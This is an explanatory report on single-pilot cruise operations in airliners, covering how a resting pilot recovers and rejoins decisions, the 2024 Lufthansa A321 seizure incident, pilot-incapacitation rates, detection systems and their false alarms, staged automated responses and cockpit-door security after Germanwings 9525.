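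Looking at the displays cannot replace talking to the other pilot. In some crews the returning captain studied the displays alone, while in others the pilot flying explained what had happened. An explanation conveys the other pilot's thinking, but it can also pass on a wrong diagnosis. If there is time, the first officer should look at the displays and form her own view before the captain explains what happened. The captain should still explain it aloud, because the pilot who had chosen Lisbon found his own mistake by doing so.

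Crews will skip this briefing under pressure unless the procedure sets aside time for it. In the A350 results, crews completed a return briefing in six of the nine illness flights but only three of the nine hydraulic flights, where there was the most to explain. Crews also exchanged information less formally, so a pilot who returned without a completed briefing was not necessarily uninformed.

#### Who decides while the first officer recovers

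The captain should finish urgent actions before starting a full briefing. Rutten and colleagues would keep the first officer away from the controls and out of decisions until she has recovered, but they doubt that crews would obey a fixed waiting time in an emergency.

A gradual return would be easier to follow than a complete ban. At the workshop whose minutes Ferraiuolo recorded, Dorothee Fischer, who led the sleep research, suggested that a pilot might be ready for one task after two minutes and for another after ten. Researchers have not yet worked out which tasks those would be. In a cautious sequence, the first officer could immediately read the displays and point out anything alarming, then help with simple tasks that the captain can check, and later take part in decisions. She would take the controls last, unless the captain could no longer fly.

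Landing calculations belong later in that sequence than their routine appearance might suggest, because they depend on choosing the right inputs. Several captains in the trials broke the ban to help with them. Whether to count on the reversers determined whether the plane could land at a nearby airport or had to fly for another hour. If a groggy pilot does the calculation, another person or system needs to check it.

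The hardest case is a captain who wakes up while the first officer is flying. The captain is still legally in command and, as several said in Munich, will want a say in any diversion. But for the first half-hour after the captain wakes, the first officer may be the better judge. Before going to sleep, the captain should therefore authorise the first officer to divert to particular airports in particular circumstances. The researchers suggest that a first officer could be allowed to begin a diversion alone only if it had been prepared in this way. After waking, the captain could warn of an immediate danger but should not overrule the plan until both pilots have reviewed it.

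#### Reopening the decision

In eight of the 18 A350 flights, the pilot flying chose an airport without waiting for the captain to recover. Four of those crews later changed their choice. The researchers therefore recommend going through the decision again once both pilots are fit, using a structured method such as FORDEC. Some crews in the trials followed no recognisable method.

Reviewing the choice of airport is worthwhile because one person made it, probably in a hurry, and the weather may have changed since. The aircraft should keep heading somewhere safe during the review, so the captain can continue towards the chosen airport. The crew should set a time to finish the review, before the alternatives are out of reach.

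Not all four changes of airport in the trials were clear improvements. One crew dropped Lisbon, which had closed. Another moved from Prestwick to Shannon, which had a longer runway and better weather. The other two switched from Keflavik and Prestwick to London after a landing calculation that left out working thrust reversers. The switch added about an hour to a flight with two failed hydraulic systems. Both pilots had taken part by then, but to catch that kind of mistake they would have had to question the figures behind the choice as well as the choice itself.

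## When the pilot at the controls stops responding

A pilot who loses consciousness cannot call a colleague back to the cockpit. This happened on 17 February 2024 on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 flying over Spain with 205 people on board. The captain had gone to the toilet, and 36 seconds after the door closed, the first officer had a seizure. For about ten minutes, nobody in the cockpit could call the captain back.

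### Ten minutes without a pilot

The aircraft was flying from Frankfurt to Seville, cruising at 35,000 feet with the autopilot and automatic thrust on. The times below are in Universal Time and come from *Technical report IN-001/2024* (2024) by CIAIAC, the Spanish investigators.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:31:30 | Captain leaves and the cockpit door closes |
| 10:32:06 | First officer's seizure begins |
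| 10:32:15 | He switches off one of the seven flight-control computers |
| 10:32:19 | He pushes hard on the right rudder pedal |
| 10:34:51 | A controller begins calling the flight and gets no answer to three calls |
| 10:39:27 | Captain starts trying the door, five times in all |
| 10:40:47 | Cabin crew call the cockpit and get no answer |
| 10:41:52 | Captain enters the emergency door code |
| 10:42:04 | First officer opens the door by hand and the captain enters |
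| 10:43:51 | Captain asks to descend and divert to Madrid |

The first officer's movements set off a caution and a warning, but nobody was able to respond. He pushed the pedal with up to 488 newtons of force, which rolled the aircraft by 5 degrees before the autopilot corrected the roll. Disconnecting the autopilot with the pedal takes 450 to 500 newtons, so he came close to disconnecting it. CIAIAC counts the autopilot as one of the barriers that prevented an accident, although nobody had certified it for that purpose.

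The controller did not raise the alarm either when the calls went unanswered. Another Lufthansa flight contacted the next sector at about the same time, and the controller assumed it was the missing one.

The door could have delayed the captain longer. The emergency code unlocks it after a set time unless someone inside moves a switch to "LOCK". Dieter Scholz, in comments on the investigators' report, points out that this switch is close to the weather-radar selector, which the first officer moved during his seizure. If he had hit the lock switch instead, the captain's code would not have opened the door.

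The captain landed in Madrid about 20 minutes later, and the first officer went to hospital. He had never noticed any symptoms of his neurological condition, so his medical examination nine months earlier could not have found it. Screening for heart disease also has limits. DeJohn, Mills and colleagues found that known heart conditions did not reliably identify which airline pilots became incapacitated in flight.

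CIAIAC concluded that a second authorised person in the cockpit, usually a flight attendant, could have recognised the seizure, raised the alarm and opened the door. Lufthansa had once required a second person but dropped the rule after deciding it did not make flights safer. The investigators asked EASA to tell airlines about the incident so that the airlines could reconsider the risk.

EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (May 2026) advises airlines to keep at least two authorised persons in the cockpit throughout the flight. The agency first gave this advice in 2015, then replaced it in 2016 with advice that each airline assess the risk and decide for itself. The new recommendation is not binding, and a national authority can accept another arrangement if the airline documents that it is equally safe, taking into account how well the aircraft withstands unintended control inputs.

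A flight attendant can stay in the cockpit during a pilot's toilet break, but doing so for an eMCO segment would take the attendant out of the cabin for two hours or more. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew. An aircraft designed for eMCO would therefore need equipment to detect an incapacitated pilot.

### How rare incapacitation is

The usual estimate of how often airline pilots become incapacitated comes from the FAA study by DeJohn, Wolbrink and Larcher (2004), *In-Flight Medical Incapacitation and Impairment of U.S. Airline Pilots*. According to Aviation Week's *FAA TRACKING*, the study identified 39 cases in about 85.7 million flight hours from 1993 to 1998, or 0.45 per million hours. These appear to be aircraft hours rather than individual pilots' hours, so the rate for a single pilot would be lower.

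*Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Rutten, Roelen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 6,300 responses to a survey of European pilots. On average, respondents had taken over from a totally incapacitated colleague once in 10,000 flight hours, more than 200 times the FAA rate. A few extreme answers raised this average, including one equivalent to a takeover every 30 hours. Pilots also used "incapacitated" loosely. The cause they mentioned most was fatigue, which official counts of medical events normally leave out.

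The risk of incapacitation also rises with age. The researchers cite estimates of 1 to 59 sudden and complete incapacitations per billion hours for pilots aged 35 to 44, and 61 to 1,040 for those aged 55 to 64. Pilots aged 60 or over may fly commercially only as part of a multi-pilot crew, so current rules would bar them from flying an eMCO segment alone. A common method of setting medical standards assumes that a second pilot in the cockpit makes an accident from incapacitation 1,000 times less likely, so regulators would need a different method when that second pilot is in a bunk.

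In ordinary cases, a second pilot can take over when the one flying is incapacitated. AAIU's *Serious Incident involving a Embraer E175-200 STD, Registration PH-EXI* (2024) describes a first officer who became incapacitated while flying the aircraft, three minutes after leaving Dublin in 2022. The captain took over, declared an emergency and landed normally. In Australia, the ATSB counted 98 incapacitations from 1975 to March 2006. Ten ended in fatal accidents, all on single-pilot flights. The count included private flying, so it does not measure the risk of eMCO, where a second pilot is on board and the autopilot is on.

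### How a colleague or a system could notice

Incapacitation can be total or partial. A pilot having a seizure can do nothing useful, while one with severe stomach pain may still manage the radio. Incapacitation can also be subtle, as when a pilot sits upright and answers questions but reacts slowly or uses poor judgement. Subtle cases are the hardest to detect, partly because the pilot may not notice the problem.

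Crews learn to suspect incapacitation when a colleague twice fails to respond properly, or fails once while the aircraft is well off its planned path. In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, the other pilot took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice, and 90 seconds on average. Rutten and colleagues argue that a monitoring system for eMCO should do about as well as a colleague.

Visits from the cabin crew would usually be a slower way to detect that the pilot has stopped responding. If someone checks every 15 minutes, a pilot who collapses at a random moment will wait seven and a half minutes on average for the next visit. A flight attendant would recognise an unconscious pilot but might not notice a confused one, especially if the crew always asks the same few questions and the pilot has learned the answers.

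Sensors could monitor the pilot continuously. A heart monitor can detect that the heart has stopped, and a camera can measure how long the eyes stay closed. But chest electrodes are uncomfortable, wrist sensors are less accurate, and sunglasses and changing light interfere with cameras. Rutten and colleagues think pilots' resistance to body sensors rules out electrodes for the heart or brain. Privacy law may also restrict the use of medical data.

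Rutten and colleagues give no numerical error rates for these sensors, but they explain that a sensitive setting produces many false warnings, while a stricter one warns too late. With a strict setting, a pilot may have been asleep or dead for several minutes before the system can reliably detect this.

An aircraft can also monitor the pilot's control inputs. Some Boeing aircraft display the message "PILOT RESPONSE" if nobody has used certain switches for a set time. Airbus was developing a similar monitor in the early 2000s, but a study of 28 pilots on 28 flights found that inputs alone were not enough to detect fatigue and that the system might also need to track eye movements. In cruise, a healthy pilot may have no reason to touch anything for a long time. A simple activity monitor could also mistake an ill pilot's movements for signs that he is well, since the Lufthansa first officer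 operated several controls in the first 46 seconds of his seizure.

A button that the pilot must press when prompted avoids the problem of quiet periods. Train drivers use similar devices. If the prompt came every ten minutes and allowed one minute for an answer, the system would detect a sudden collapse after six minutes on average and eleven at most. More frequent prompts would shorten the delay but interrupt the pilot more often. People can also learn to respond without thinking, and an unconscious person can hold a control down, as happened with a foot pedal in the 2003 Waterfall rail accident in Australia.

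No single method detects every kind of incapacitation, so Rutten and colleagues recommend combining them. They class a failure to detect incapacitation as major, which means it should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. That target is too easy for total incapacitation, because at the FAA rate of one case in 2.2 million hours, even a detector that never worked would meet it. If regulators classed a failure to detect total incapacitation as catastrophic, with a limit of one in a billion hours, the detector could miss no more than about 1 case in 450.

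Pilots in the survey reported taking over from a subtly incapacitated colleague about once in 1,667 hours. If that figure is roughly right, a detector could miss no more than 1 in 60 of these cases and still meet the same limit for a major failure. No sensor has been shown to do that, and nobody records partial incapacitation systematically enough to give a reliable rate.

### Why most alarms would be false

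False alarms are a worse problem for an incapacitation detector than for automatic recall, because incapacitation is so much rarer. Suppose airlines fly 10 million hours with one pilot at the controls, and pilots become incapacitated at the FAA rate of 0.45 per million flight hours. Assume also, with figures invented for this example, that the detector catches 99% of cases and gives one false alarm in 10,000 hours.

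genuine alarms = 10,000,000 × 0.45/1,000,000 × 0.99 ≈ 4.5

false alarms = 10,000,000 / 10,000 = 1,000

About 1 alarm in 225 would be genuine. An individual pilot might experience only one false alarm in a career, so the detector would not seem unreliable. But a system that started a diversion at every alarm would divert more than 200 healthy crews for each incapacitated pilot. Half the alarms would be genuine only if the detector gave no more than one false alarm in about 2.2 million hours.

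Asking the pilot a question is a much easier way to improve the odds that an alarm is real. If healthy pilots answered 999 times in 1,000, only one of the 1,000 false alarms would remain alongside the 4.5 genuine ones, so about four in five of the remaining alarms would be real. This works if the pilot is unconscious, but a confused pilot might press the button to answer and cancel a genuine alarm. The system should therefore keep watching after an answer and ask something harder if the warning signs continue.

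The calculation also treats a sleeping pilot as healthy, so an alarm that wakes the captain counts as a false medical alarm even though it is useful. Judging by the A320 experiment, unintended sleep may be far more common than illness.

### A response in stages

The system should begin with actions that do little harm if the alarm is false. The times in the sequence below are illustrative, and a manufacturer would have to test them with tired pilots.

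| Stage | What the system does | When | Cost if the pilot is well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Asks the captain to respond, first with a light and a chime, then with a loud alarm | As soon as the signs appear | A few seconds' distraction |
| Call for help | Wakes the first officer and alerts the cabin crew | After one minute without an answer | Lost sleep |
| Stable flight | Keeps the autopilot on the cleared route and altitude | From the start | None |
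| Report | Tells air traffic control that the pilot is not responding | Soon after the call for help, unless someone answers | Extra work for controllers |
| Diversion or landing | Chooses an airport and flies there | If neither pilot can act in time | A needless diversion, or a riskier landing |

The call should reach the first officer and the cabin crew at the same time, because a flight attendant may get to the cockpit within a minute and can give first aid while the first officer is still waking up. The bunk alarm should state the reason for the call, since the captain cannot explain it. However, Rutten and colleagues warn that the first officer may be too groggy to take it in. A cockpit display should repeat the message.

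The aircraft should stay on its cleared route, because an unannounced turn could take it towards other traffic. Rutten and colleagues want at least the autopilot's basic functions to survive system failures, which would require a more robust autopilot than current ones. If an engine failed over the Himalayas after the captain collapsed, the aircraft would be unable to hold its altitude and would drift down towards the mountains. The researchers would require automatic ground avoidance on such routes or ban eMCO there.

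An automatic message to controllers would have prevented the mistaken assumption on the Lufthansa flight. It should state only the known facts: the pilot has not responded, the second pilot has been called, and the aircraft is set to stay on its route. Announcing "pilot incapacitation" would go beyond those facts, as the King Air landing near Denver showed.

When the first officer arrives, she should check that the aircraft is under control and then make sure the captain cannot interfere with it. Rutten and colleagues warn that she and the cabin crew may not know who is in charge, particularly if the cabin crew do not realise she has just woken up. A briefing before departure could settle who is in charge. The captain might also be awake but overwhelmed, for example by a panic attack set off by an engine fault. If she were alerted only to the engine fault, she might assume the captain was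 dealing with it.

A diversion can normally wait for the pilot who is out of the seat, even if she needs half an hour to recover. The system should start one sooner only if the last suitable airport is about to go out of range. It should land the aircraft, as Garmin Autoland can, only if neither pilot becomes able to do so.

### Whether to ignore an unfit pilot's inputs

An incapacitated pilot can be more dangerous than an empty seat because they may move the controls involuntarily. CIAIAC examined 287 incapacitation reports in the European database from 2019 to October 2024. In three, a pilot suddenly became incapacitated and did this, and in two of those the autopilot disconnected. Both pilots were in the cockpit each time, and the healthy one took over at once. If the healthy pilot had been in a bunk, the aircraft might have flown for several minutes with neither a pilot nor an autopilot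 in control. Rutten and colleagues say that designers must prevent such interference, but do not explain how.

The most direct solution is for the system to ignore the pilot's inputs once it has classed the pilot as unfit, but it could be wrong. In the example above, about one in five alarms that remain after the system queries the pilot would involve a healthy pilot. The captain might have missed the question while putting on an oxygen mask or fighting a fire, and would then be locked out of the controls in an emergency with no colleague to restore access. A lockout would also conflict with the override that EASA's guidance requires for Level 2 artificial intelligence.

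A captain could regain control through a deliberate sequence, such as pressing two separate buttons in order, that random movements during a seizure would be unlikely to reproduce. But one purposeful action is poor evidence that a pilot is fit to fly. The Lufthansa first officer opened the cockpit door while he was still pale, sweating and moving strangely, and later he could not remember it.

Filtering some of the captain's inputs seems safer than blocking them all. If the captain doesn't answer a query, the autopilot could stay on despite a single push on a pedal or control, and the aircraft could ask for confirmation before shutting down an engine or locking the door. The radio, oxygen and call button would work normally. A captain who confirmed an input would get full control back immediately. This would sometimes return control to a confused pilot, but that risk is easier to accept than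 leaving a healthy captain unable to fly, because the first officer would still be on her way.

Simple physical measures would reduce the need for any filter. EASA's 2026 recommendation asks airlines to consider having a pilot who is alone wear shoulder straps. The straps could keep an unconscious pilot from slumping onto the controls, although they would not have kept the Lufthansa first officer's foot off the pedal.

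### Germanwings Flight 9525

None of these measures would have identified the danger on Germanwings Flight 9525. On 24 March 2015, the captain of the Airbus A320 left the cockpit during the flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The first officer kept him locked out and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The aircraft flew into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

The first officer was physically able to fly, made precise inputs, and could have answered a query or pressed a button on time. A system could have detected the danger only from his commands to the aircraft, since no pilot flying over the Alps has a reason to select an altitude of 100 feet. Alerting the captain would have achieved little, because he was already trying to get through the cockpit door.

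It is hard to design a cockpit door that keeps attackers out without letting one pilot lock out the other. The emergency code lets the crew open the door from outside if the pilot at the controls has collapsed. The lock switch lets a healthy pilot keep out an attacker who has learned the code, but a pilot with bad intentions can also use it to keep out a colleague. If the first officer could override the lock from outside, an attacker might force her to do it. eMCO would worsen this problem by keeping one pilot outside the door for two hours at a time, unless the rest area were inside the secured part of the aircraft.

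The aircraft's system could block any descent into terrain, whatever the pilot selected. That is a narrower task than judging the pilot's intentions, and it would protect against mistakes as well as deliberate acts. But pilots sometimes have to land where there is no runway, as the crew of US Airways Flight 1549 did on the Hudson River. Without an override for such emergencies, the system could prevent a healthy crew from making the only landing available, but a pilot who wanted to crash could use the override too.

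With a second person in the cockpit, the aircraft does not have to make that judgement. A flight attendant might not be able to overpower a pilot, but could open the door or call for help. Some airlines objected in 2015 that letting more people into the cockpit created greater security risks than it removed. EASA now says that experience in the United States, China, Japan and parts of Europe does not support this objection. It also points to medical certification, psychological support and peer support programmes, which may help a pilot before the flight begins. For deliberate acts, these measures are a better first defence than a lockout, which would have to treat every healthy pilot as a possible threat to stop a very rare dangerous one.
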